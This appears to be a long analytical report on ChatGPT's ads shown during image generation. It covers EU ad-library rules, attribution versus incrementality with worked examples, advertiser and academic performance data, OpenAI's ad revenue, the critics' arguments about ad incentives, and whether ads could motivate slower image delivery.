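OpenAI requires ads to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT. Its ad policies allow it to remove an ad that imitates ChatGPT's look or voice closely enough to mislead users. This matters especially for the visual format, because an advertiser's pictures appear close to the picture the user asked for. In the United States, where OpenAI is testing these visual ads, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against ads whose format misleads people about whether they are ads.

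The European Union will probably require more public information about ChatGPT's ads from January 2027. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which sets extra duties for online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The announcement focuses on assessing and reducing risks and does not mention an ad library, but Article 39 of the Act requires one from very large search engines that show ads.

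The library must be public and searchable. It must include each ad, the advertiser, who paid for the ad, when it ran, the main criteria used to target particular groups, and how many people it reached. Entries must stay available for a year after the ad last appears. The Act's separate rule on labeling ads applies to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not make it subject to that rule. Older EU law already requires online ads to be clearly identifiable.

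The library might not have to include ads shown during image generation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, likewise described the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Making a picture of a fox involves no web search. OpenAI might therefore argue that the duty doesn't cover an ad shown during the wait, while the Commission could respond that the ad appears in the same service and interface.

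The question has no practical effect while the test remains in the United States. If OpenAI brings the format to Europe and includes it in the library, outsiders could see which companies use it and how many people their ads reach. Outsiders still could not tell how well the ads match users' requests, because the law does not require the library to contain conversations and forbids it from including users' personal data.

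## What advertisers have measured

By early December 2026, no advertiser or measurement company appeared to have published results for the visual ad format. On 5 October, the day it announced the format, OpenAI published results from three advertisers: WeightWatchers, the wellness brand Dose and Portland Leather. These predate the format's test, so they concern ChatGPT ads in general. Readers can judge them better by separating the purchases an ad causes from those that only follow it.

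### Attribution and incrementality

Attribution is the rule an advertiser uses to credit a purchase to an ad. Suppose a runner clicks a ChatGPT ad for a pair of shoes on Monday, clicks a Google ad for the same pair on Wednesday, and then buys them. Under last-click attribution, the Google ad gets all the credit. Multi-touch attribution splits it, perhaps half to each ad. But the runner may have decided to buy the shoes before seeing either ad, in which case the ads get credit under both rules for a sale the shop would have made anyway.

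Incrementality is the share of purchases that would not have happened without the ad. To estimate it, the advertiser needs to know what similar people do when they don't get the ad. Rijo pointed out in his article on the WeightWatchers result that a list of the ads a buyer encountered before purchasing can't provide that information.

A geographic experiment can test whether ads increase sales. The advertiser sorts cities or regions into two groups with similar past sales and runs the ads in only one group. After a few weeks, it compares the groups' total sales, including sales to people who never clicked on an ad. This method suits ChatGPT because it doesn't require tracking individual users, and OpenAI gives advertisers only totals.

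In this example with invented numbers, a shop normally sells the same amount in each of two groups of regions. It spends $6,000 on ChatGPT ads in one group.

| | Regions with ads | Comparison regions |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | 1,060 | 1,000 |
| Purchases credited to ChatGPT ads | 100 | 0 |

Attribution gives the ads 100 purchases, at $60 each. The comparison gives a different answer:

purchases caused by the ads = 1,060 − 1,000 = 60

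cost per purchase caused = $6,000 ÷ 60 = $100

So if the ads caused no sales beyond the 100 credited to them, 40 of those purchases would have happened anyway. If the shop makes $80 on each sale before advertising costs, it would conclude from the attribution report that the campaign earned $2,000, when it actually lost $1,200.

Attribution can also miss purchases. If someone sees an ad, remembers the shop, and types in its address the next week to buy something, the purchase adds to sales in the regions with ads, but no click connects it to the ad.

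The main difficulty with geographic experiments is random variation in sales. If sales in the two groups often differ by 50 purchases by chance, a gap of 60 could reflect a true effect of 10 or of 110. To make the effect easier to detect, the advertiser can run the test for longer, use more regions or spend more on ads. The effect of a small campaign may still be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

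Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI gains 20 measurement partners for ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI described its work on incrementality as "still in its early stages". The company is exploring geographic experiments with the measurement firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic.

### The three results OpenAI published

In May, OpenAI promised outside measurement but had no partners or exact timeline. Digiday explained that advertisers want outside measurement because otherwise a platform seems to be judging its own performance. By October, OpenAI had named 20 companies in measurement roles. *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT Ads more measurable* (Scanlon, 2026) presented OpenAI's new measurement tools as an answer to advertisers' complaints.

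WeightWatchers' result came from DV Rockerbox, an attribution tool owned by the ad-checking company DoubleVerify. The cost per acquisition for ChatGPT ads was 15.3% lower than the "blended" benchmark for paid search. Cost per acquisition is ad spending divided by the number of purchases or sign-ups credited to the ads.

DoubleVerify did not publish the actual costs, the amount spent, the dates or the number of acquisitions. A gap of 15.3% would be fairly reliable with 2,000 acquisitions, but if there were only 40, a few more could have produced it. DoubleVerify also did not say which method it used. Rockerbox can run incrementality tests as well as multi-touch attribution, but the word "attributed" suggests that this was not a test of what the ads caused.

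That could reverse the comparison. Take the $100 and $84.70 again, and suppose that search ads caused 80% of the purchases credited to them while ChatGPT ads caused 60% of theirs:

search: $100 ÷ 0.8 = $125 per purchase caused

ChatGPT: $84.70 ÷ 0.6 = about $141 per purchase caused

ChatGPT would then be the more expensive of the two. If the percentages were reversed, its advantage would be much larger than 15.3%. This is quite possible, because some people who click a search ad typed the company's name and were already on their way to its website. WeightWatchers' "blended" benchmark probably averages such searches with more general ones, but the mix is not public.

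Of the three results, only Dose's concerns incrementality. WorkMagic found a statistically significant lift in purchases, meaning one larger than chance would easily explain, and 67% of the incremental purchases came from new customers. WorkMagic is one of OpenAI's partners for geographic experiments, so it may have used one here, but *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, which summarizes the announcement, doesn't give the study's design, sample or dates.

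It also doesn't report the size of the lift, and a significant effect can be small. If the ads caused 60 purchases, 67% would mean about 40 came from new customers. Whether that was a good result depends on what Dose paid for the ads. If they cost $2,000, Dose paid $50 for each new customer, and if they cost $20,000, it paid $500.

Portland Leather's result is the least informative about sales. According to the measurement company Triple Whale, 93% of the visitors who came from Portland Leather's ChatGPT ads were new, but OpenAI's announcement included no purchase figures and no comparison with other advertising. If 90% of the visitors from Portland Leather's other ads were also new, 93% would be unremarkable.

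The result also depends on how Triple Whale defines "new." Tracking software commonly recognizes returning visitors by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, so an existing customer who switches from a laptop to a phone or clears their cookies can look new. The announcement did not include how Triple Whale handled this, the number of visitors, or the period measured.

OpenAI chose which cases to feature. Sixteen days later, its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. With so many campaigns, some would do well by luck even if the average one lost money. The three results are therefore evidence that ChatGPT ads can work for some companies, but they are little help in predicting what another advertiser will get.

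### Sales data from online shops

The best independent evidence comes from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. They used sales records from online shops, which the market-intelligence company Grips Intelligence gave them for free. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes the study's design. The data ended on 22 August and covered only the standard ad below a reply, so this study has no data on the visual format either.

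Kaiser and Schulze assessed the ads on 387 websites, of which 102 had complete revenue data. The main results are:

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

Revenue per visit was lower for ChatGPT ads because fewer visitors bought anything. Those who did buy spent about as much as buyers from Google. Dividing revenue per visit by the share of visits with a purchase gives roughly $240 per order for ChatGPT ads and $210 for Google.

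The last row depends on the price of a click. Kaiser and Schulze used $1.72, the price paid by the largest publicly known ChatGPT advertising account, which gives a return of $0.89 ÷ $1.72, or about $0.52 per dollar. To match Google's return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost $0.89 ÷ 3.40, or about $0.26. A shop that paid $3 per click, the bottom of OpenAI's recommended range for starting bids, would get back about $0.30 per dollar. One account is weak evidence of what clicks generally cost, but the ads would still have been poor value at half of $1.72.

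Of the 102 advertisers, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). This may be partly because many of them were running small trials. At the average purchase rate of 0.37%, an advertiser would need about 270 visits to expect one purchase, and an advertiser with 100 visits would have a 69% chance of getting none.

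The comparison with Google counts purchases made on visits that followed an ad click, whether or not the ad caused them. Some of Google's $2.45 comes from people who would have found the shop anyway. And if someone clicks a ChatGPT ad, then returns through Google a week later and buys something, a visit-by-visit count can credit the sale to Google. Both problems would favor Google, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole sixfold gap in returns.

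Paid clicks also led to purchases less often than clicks on ChatGPT's own unpaid links. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that before ads arrived, 2.21% of visits from unpaid links led to a purchase, six times the rate for paid visits. This makes it harder to attribute the low paid rate to ChatGPT's users in general. Someone who follows a link in an answer has probably asked about the product, while someone who clicks the ad underneath may only be curious.

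Another part of the study resembles a geographic experiment with whole countries as the regions. OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, and the European Union had none until two days after the data ended. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries before and after ads arrived, with the EU as the control group. They also compared each shop's unpaid visits from ChatGPT with its unpaid visits from Google search, to cancel out general changes in the shop's popularity.

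Unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6% to 8% after ads arrived. The people who still came were as likely to buy as before. OpenAI did not choose at random which countries got ads, so other differences between them could have contributed to the drop.

Ads Manager does not show the cost of losing free visits. If a shop with average purchase rates used to get 1,000 unpaid visits a month from ChatGPT, losing 7% of them would mean 70 fewer visits and about 1.5 fewer purchases. Replacing those purchases through ads would take about 420 paid clicks, which would cost over $700 at $1.72 each. And if some people now click a shop's ad instead of a free link to the same shop, attribution credits the ad with sales that the shop was already getting.

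The paper is still under review, but its findings fit what some ad buyers were seeing. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reported on 31 August that many agencies were not getting the results they had expected.

*ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026), published on 24 November, covers a more positive report from Natural Intelligence, which owns the financial comparison site BestMoney. The figure again covers ChatGPT ads as a whole. A share of conversions is hard to interpret without the share of spending. Getting 1% of conversions would be a good return on 0.5% of the company's finance advertising budget, but a bad return on 5%. Natural Intelligence's marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, argued for measuring "lift, not last click", in other words incrementality.

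### Click-through rates and prices

The most quoted click-through rate for ChatGPT ads is 0.91%. State of Brand's *OpenAI Just Opened ChatGPT Ads to Everyone* (2026) credits the figure to the trade magazine Adweek and compares it with a benchmark of about 6.4% for Google search.

The 0.91% figure dates from May at the latest, when ChatGPT had hundreds of advertisers instead of tens of thousands and OpenAI had only just introduced pay-per-click pricing. OpenAI has since changed both the ads and the way it sells them, so today's rate could be well above or below that. No named advertiser or trade publication seems to have reported a later average.

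Google search is also a demanding comparison, because people who search for "running shoes" often want a list of places to buy them, which an ad can provide. Display ads, the banners and pictures on ordinary websites, are closer to what OpenAI shows during image generation, since the user is there for something else. An older benchmark from the advertising-software company WordStream put the average click-through rate for Google's display ads at about 0.5%. By that standard 0.91% is respectable, though it comes from ads below replies, which OpenAI can match to a question the user has just asked.

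Prices have fallen since the launch, when OpenAI charged $60 for a thousand impressions. The minimum spend had also dropped to $50,000 by April. AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI’s New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth* reported that the minimum was originally $200,000 and that some advertisers had trouble spending that much because OpenAI had too few places to show their ads.

By the time ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, The Keyword reported CPMs of $15 to $40, depending on the category. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month*, reported that CPMs had fallen as low as $25 by April and linked the fall partly to advertisers' difficulty in showing what their impressions had achieved.

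At a click-through rate of 0.91%, a CPM of $60 equals about $6.60 per click, and a CPM of $25 equals about $2.75. Both are above the $1.72 per click in Kaiser and Schulze's study. Their account may have had a higher click-through rate or a lower price per impression, or they may have bid low in an auction for clicks.

OpenAI did not publish a price when it announced the visual format. Advertisers may pay more for it because the pictures are larger and the user is waiting with nothing to read, or less because an image request often gives OpenAI little information for choosing a relevant ad.

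### Measuring an ad that disappears

Older results are a poor guide to the new placement because OpenAI used to keep ads out of it. According to Rijo, OpenAI's help pages stated in April that ads did not appear after a user generated an image. Advertisers have therefore been able to collect data only since the test began, and the ad is harder to measure because it appears only briefly.

The most basic problem is whether an ad stays on screen long enough. The Media Rating Council, the American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, counts an ordinary display ad as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for at least one continuous second. For a video ad, the minimum is two seconds. An ad shown during a 20-second wait would easily meet the standard, and even one that loads four seconds into a six-second wait could meet it.

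The standard measures whether a person had the opportunity to see an ad. Suppose three people ask for a picture. One watches the screen for 20 seconds, one leaves the phone on the table and makes coffee, and one switches to another app as soon as the ad loads. The ad is viewable for the first two, although only the first has looked at it. The ad loaded for the third person shouldn't count as a viewable impression, but it could still count as an ordinary one, depending on OpenAI's rules.

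Advertisers would learn more from the number of seconds each ad was on screen with ChatGPT open. That would also allow a fair comparison between faster and slower image models. OpenAI has the data to report this. Schwartz, who saw one of the ads in November, gave no performance figures for the format, and none seem to have come out since.

Accidental clicks could distort the results in the other direction. The ad sits close to the picture, often on a small touchscreen, and disappears just when the user is most likely to reach for the picture. Someone who taps to enlarge the image a fraction of a second too early may open the advertiser's website instead. There is no published evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI charges only for valid clicks, but a single mistaken tap by a real person is hard to distinguish from a deliberate one.

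If 30 out of 100 clicks at $3 each were accidental, the advertiser would have paid $300 for 70 deliberate clicks, or about $4.29 each. The accidental clicks would also inflate its click-through rate, so a high rate for the visual format would be little evidence of interest without figures for what people did next. Many visits that end within a second or two would suggest mistaken taps.

Some people who like an ad won't click it, because they want to see their picture first, and the ad is gone once the picture appears. They may look up the company later and buy something, but there will be no ad click to connect to the sale.

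Since August, some advertisers have been able to see part of this in Ads Manager, where OpenAI reports view-through conversions, which are purchases or sign-ups by people who saw an ad but did not click it. OpenAI counts them only within one day of the view, lists them in a separate column, and leaves them out of cost per acquisition, bidding and billing, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*.

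A one-day window is short for many of the products that a picture might sell. Someone who sees a sofa in an attractive living room may spend a month choosing one. But a longer window would include more purchases that the ad didn't cause, and even a one-day window can include some. If a large retailer shows an ad to 100,000 people, and one in a thousand would have bought something from the retailer that day anyway, Ads Manager could report about 100 view-through conversions for an ad that had no effect.

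OpenAI is right to keep these purchases separate from the others, but as a result, an advertiser that looks only at cost per acquisition will undervalue an ad that people remember but don't click. This matters more for the visual format than for the standard ad, because OpenAI designed the visual format partly to introduce people to new brands.

A geographic experiment compares total sales, so it would include late purchases, and accidental clicks would not affect the result. To test the visual format, though, the advertiser would have to switch off only the ads shown during image generation in one group of regions and leave its other ChatGPT ads running in both groups. OpenAI's instructions for the multi-image ad do not describe a way to choose the placement. A small test might also produce too few extra sales to detect.

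OpenAI could run a more precise experiment itself. When an ad was about to appear during image generation, OpenAI could show it to a random half of users and withhold it from the rest, then compare how many people in each half bought from the advertiser. Advertisers already send OpenAI the purchase data needed for this comparison. OpenAI could also show the same ad to another group below an ordinary reply, to test whether the ad works better or worse while users wait for an image.

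## What advertising earns OpenAI, and the dispute over its incentives

OpenAI reports revenue for ChatGPT advertising as a whole, but not for the visual ad format. Annualized ad revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to $3 billion in early December. That is still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue and even smaller relative to its spending. Critics are more concerned about what OpenAI might do to increase ad revenue than about the current amount.

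### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI reports its ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to twelve months. A business that takes in $8.2 million a day has a run rate of about $3 billion, even if it has kept that pace for only a week.

| When | Annualized ad revenue |
|---|---|
| Late March, about six weeks into the pilot | $100 million |
| End of August | $1 billion |
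| Before the holiday sales | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the last two figures at an industry event. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online advertising, so the pace may not last. The figure for January or February will be a better guide.

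The number of advertisers grew faster than revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the number had risen from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. Annual revenue per advertiser therefore fell from about $50,000 ($1 billion divided by 20,000) to about $20,000 ($2 billion divided by 100,000). The dates of the revenue and advertiser figures don't match exactly, but the drop fits OpenAI's opening of Ads Manager to small businesses.

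Expansion into more countries also contributed to the growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that OpenAI listed 63 countries for advertisers by 24 September and 83 a month later.

For 2026 as a whole, OpenAI projected ad revenue of $2.5 billion, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* reported in the spring. A run rate of $3 billion seems to beat that target, but the two numbers measure different things. A generous estimate of the year's actual revenue assumes that in each period OpenAI was already earning at the next rate it would report:

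| Period | Assumed yearly rate | Weeks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to late March | $0.1 billion | 6 | $0.01 billion |
| Late March to end of August | $1 billion | 23 | $0.44 billion |
| September to November | $2 billion | 13 | $0.50 billion |
| December | $3 billion | 4.4 | $0.25 billion |

The total is about $1.2 billion, less than half the target. OpenAI will miss its projection for the year unless December was far better than Cyber Monday.

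The company also projected $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. Starting from $1.2 billion, its ad revenue would have to triple every year for four years. Google took fifteen years to grow from about $1.4 billion in ad revenue in 2003 to more than $100 billion in 2018. Facebook took eleven years to grow from about $1.9 billion in 2010 to more than $100 billion in 2021.

MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reported that New Street Research, a firm that advises investors, forecast more than $100 billion in ad revenue for OpenAI in under four years. It called the projection "remarkably bullish". One argument for the forecast is that OpenAI can win budgets that companies already spend elsewhere, whereas Google and Facebook had to help create the online advertising market.

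John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, was more skeptical. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026), he called OpenAI's August announcement "thirsty" and concluded that ChatGPT's ads are not a repeat of Google's rise, although he thinks OpenAI is hoping for one.

### A small part of revenue and a smaller part of costs

OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Ads, at $3 billion, make up about 6% of that. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) put the total above $40 billion in mid-August, so the $1 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI announced two weeks later was at most 2.5% of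 it.

Some articles from September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales through cloud companies. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, OpenAI's rival Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales made through partners. The $70 billion figure comes from applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI. Ads would be about 4% of that figure.

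The $50 billion total had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below what OpenAI expected internally, which implies an expectation of roughly $62 billion. To close that gap, the ad business would have to be about five times its size at the time. The ad business was growing, though, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that it was "scaling rapidly".

OpenAI spends much more than it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company would spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it brings in, about 80% above its earlier forecast. A full year of ads at the Cyber Monday pace would bring in $3 billion, enough to cover 24 days of that shortfall. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion,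 which implies operating costs of about $23.5 billion. Ads at the same pace would cover 3% of the quarter's costs.

OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026. It had spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Zitron put the 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, while TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put it at $21 billion. The smaller figure is the $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue, so the larger one probably includes accounting charges from outside the day-to-day business.

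OpenAI is also trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before a stock market listing planned for 2027. Investors paying that price expect rapid growth, and ads are one of the few parts of the business where OpenAI can currently show it.

### What the wait for an image could earn

The revenue from ads shown during image generation depends on four numbers:

revenue per day = images per day × share made by US users on plans with ads × share of those waits with an ad × CPM ÷ 1,000

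OpenAI has published only a rough figure for the first. It is 4 billion images a week, or about 571 million a day, not all of which could carry an ad. The two shares below are assumptions. The CPMs are the low and high ends of the range that The Keyword reported in the spring for standard ads.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Images per day | 571 million | 571 million |
| Share made by US users on plans with ads | 5% | 15% |
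| Share of those waits with an ad | 5% | 50% |
| CPM | $15 | $40 |
| Revenue per day | about $21,000 | about $1.7 million |
| Revenue per year | about $8 million | about $626 million |

The high case is 80 times the low one. The format would earn OpenAI a negligible amount in the low case and about a fifth as much as its whole ad business at the Cyber Monday pace in the high case. While the format is still a test, the low case is probably more accurate and may itself be too high.

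In June, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported a CPM of $25, which is between the two cases. If advertisers pay by the click instead, at the click-through rate of 0.91% and the price of $1.72 a click from the previous section, an impression earns OpenAI 0.0091 × $1.72, or about 1.6 cents. This is close to the 1.5 cents of the low case.

Both cases may overstate how much revenue the format adds. One request can produce several images during a single wait, so there would be fewer waits than images. An advertiser with a fixed budget of $10,000 a month may also pay for ads during image generation by buying fewer ads below replies, in which case OpenAI still earns $10,000.

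A single ad impression earns 1.5 cents in the low case and 4 cents in the high case. When OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, it charged developers about 0.9 cents for a square low-quality image, 3.4 cents for medium quality and 13.3 cents for high quality. Those prices are a year old, and OpenAI has replaced the model more than once since. At those prices, one ad would pay for a low-quality image in either case, but a medium-quality image only in the high case. Even then, it would cover less than a third of the price of a high-quality image.

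Most waits would have no ad, though. The revenue averages 0.075 cents per image in the low case and 2 cents in the high case across all images made by US users on plans with ads. So the ads could plausibly cover much of the cost of free images only if OpenAI showed them often. The price OpenAI charges developers probably includes some profit, so the actual cost of making an image may be lower.

### OpenAI's case for ads

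OpenAI argues that ads let people who can't or won't pay use ChatGPT. In its August post on reaching $1 billion, OpenAI listed ads as a source of income alongside subscriptions, business contracts and developer fees, and said they help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

OpenAI wants such a source because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. On 2 December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). With 1.2 billion weekly users, that leaves about 1.1 billion who don't pay. The computers that answer them still cost money, and ads can raise it from people who won't subscribe.

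Advertising has raised little so far. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to about $2.70 a year for each of those 1.1 billion people, compared with $96 a year from a person who pays $8 a month for Go. Investors, paying customers and ads together fund free use, which could continue without the ad revenue. OpenAI could strengthen its argument by publishing what free use costs and by raising the limits on free accounts as ad revenue grows, so that users could see what they get from the ads.

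OpenAI also claims that it puts trust before revenue. In the same post, it called trust its "North Star" and reported that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong as ads spread to new countries, but it published no figures. Some of this is plausible on commercial grounds, because subscriptions and other sales bring in more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's revenue. A user who leaves because of ads won't become a subscriber, and a Plus subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, as much as 9,600 ad impressions at a CPM of $25.

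### The critics' case

The best-known critic used to work there. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI as a researcher, resigned on the day the ad test began. Two days later, the New York Times published her essay *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*

Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not argue that ads are wrong in themselves. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worried that later ones might not, because a company that depends on ad revenue has a growing reason to override its own rules. She cited Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned the votes and weakened the control.

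She thought the stakes were higher with ChatGPT because people had told it about their health, relationships and beliefs while assuming it had nothing to sell them. Advertising based on these conversations could influence people in ways that neither they nor researchers yet understand.

Hitzig also argued that ads are not the only alternative to a product that only the rich can afford. Businesses that profit heavily from AI could pay a surcharge that supports free use. If a company does run ads, an independent body with real power could control how it uses conversations, or users could hold their data through a trust or cooperative. None of these would be easy. A surcharge, for instance, would give business customers a reason to switch to a cheaper competitor, and OpenAI is already losing ground in that market.

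Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its own argument on 4 February in *Claude is a space to think*. It promised that Claude would have no ads beside conversations, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placement. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one with ads also considers whether this is a chance to sell something.

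OpenAI responds to that example by saying that its chat model doesn't see the ads. But Anthropic also objected to ads kept separate from the answers. It argued that they give a company a reason to get people to use the product longer and return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It added that companies tend to expand advertising once they build it into their revenue targets.

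Anthropic has an interest in this argument. It competes with OpenAI and ran a Super Bowl commercial that mocked chatbots with ads. It earns most of its money from businesses, so giving up ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Huxiu reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic did not rule out introducing ads later, and promised only to explain its reasons if it did.

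Sam Altman replied on X that the commercial was dishonest because OpenAI would never run ads like the ones it showed. He accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people and said OpenAI wanted to reach the many people who can't pay for a subscription. His point about reach is fair, although Claude also has a free plan. That point doesn't answer the claim about incentives, which concerns how OpenAI's ads may change over several years.

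Other companies had taken different positions by then. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot, though Google already showed them in its AI search results. Microsoft had put ads in Copilot. Perplexity, an AI search company that had been trying ads since 2024, was phasing them out in February because it feared users would stop trusting its answers. Google and Microsoft can fund a free chatbot with revenue from their other businesses, so their choices are weak evidence of what OpenAI can afford.

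US Senator Ed Markey raised some of the same concerns in letters to OpenAI and other AI companies on 22 January, before ChatGPT showed any ads. He warned that a chatbot's conversational style could make advertising harder to recognize, and that companies might exploit users' trust and what users reveal about themselves. He was particularly concerned about young people. OpenAI's rules for the February test addressed some of these concerns, but OpenAI itself was responsible for enforcing them.

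### Ten months of evidence

OpenAI has kept its main promises where outsiders can check them. Ads are labeled and appear in their own space, subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans see none, and Free users can turn ads off in return for lower limits. OpenAI also still rejects ads from whole industries that advertise heavily elsewhere.

Under these promises, OpenAI has expanded the ads from one country to more than 80, from a small card to carousels and rows of pictures, and from the end of a reply to the wait while an image generates. Its earlier rule against ads after image generation was a product decision, not one of the five principles, so OpenAI could drop it without breaking a promise. The same was true when it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations seeking medical advice.

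Falling ad prices help explain the expansion. If every advertiser had paid a CPM of $60 in March, a run rate of $100 million would have required 1.7 billion impressions a year. At a CPM of $25, $3 billion requires 120 billion impressions, which is 72 times as many for 30 times the revenue. These totals are only illustrative because some advertisers pay by the click, but a company whose ad prices fall has to find more places for ads or more people to show them to.

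This record makes it hard to decide between the two sides. Hitzig predicted that the early ads would follow the rules, so both she and OpenAI would expect ten months of mostly kept promises. More ads also don't prove harm, since a user may prefer looking at an ad to looking at a progress bar. The record supports a narrower version of the critics' argument, that OpenAI tends to eventually put ads in places its principles don't rule out, but not the stronger claim that ad revenue has already led it to break those principles.

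Later events could show more clearly which account is right. Hitzig's would gain support if OpenAI put ads on the Plus plan, made ad labels fainter or removed the free way to avoid ads. Dropping a profitable ad format because users disliked it, and publishing the figures behind that decision, would support the company's account.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), published on 6 December, supports the critics. It described a shift in the company's goals from gaining users toward short-term revenue. Huxiu called the new goal "time-discounted revenue", which suggests that a dollar earned soon counts for more than one earned later. In January, OpenAI had justified ads by saying they would help it reach more people, and had promised to value long-term trust over revenue. The new goal seems to conflict with both. However, it applies to all of OpenAI's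 products, and the company may pursue it by selling more subscriptions, which would remove ads for people who buy Plus.

### Does the ad give OpenAI a reason to keep people waiting?

OpenAI has less incentive to prolong waits than ads shown only during a wait might suggest, because it charges by the impression or the click, not by the second. An ad that stays on screen for 40 seconds counts as one impression, the same as an ad that stays for 10.

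Slow images also cost OpenAI money. Suppose a picture costs 3 cents to make, and a new model makes it in half the time with half the computing. OpenAI saves 1.5 cents, as much as it would earn from showing one ad at a CPM of $15. Users who get their pictures sooner may also make more of them, which gives OpenAI more chances to show ads. And if ChatGPT were much slower than Gemini, some people would make their pictures with Gemini instead.

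OpenAI's incentive to delay pictures grows as waits get very short. If an ad takes four seconds to load and a picture takes five, hardly anyone will have time to read the ad, and advertisers will stop paying. OpenAI could then hold back the finished picture for a few seconds. This would take no extra computing and might save a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the high case. A longer wait could also bring more clicks, make room for a second ad or persuade advertisers to bid more.

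OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and deliberately delaying images would break the spirit of that promise. Outsiders would find such a delay difficult to detect. The better test would compare requests with and without an ad, using the same prompts, plan and model at the same time of day. Comparing Free users with Plus subscribers would be inconclusive, because a company may give paying customers faster service for reasons unrelated to ads.

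If waits typically differ from the average by about eight seconds, researchers would need roughly 1,000 requests with ads and 1,000 without to have a good chance of detecting a one-second delay. Even if they found a difference, the cause might be that OpenAI shows ads on requests it expects to take longer. OpenAI could rule this out by withholding ads at random. Its own records would be more direct evidence, since they could show whether finished pictures reach the screen immediately. Internal targets that reward staff for the time users spend with an ad would also be more direct evidence.

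There is no public evidence that OpenAI has slowed image generation for the sake of ads, and the known facts suggest it has not. A month after announcing the format, OpenAI released a model that it described as 50% faster, and in the reported sightings the ad disappeared when the picture was ready. Neither fact shows whether Free users wait longer with an ad than without one, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured this.

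## Experiments and surveys on how people respond

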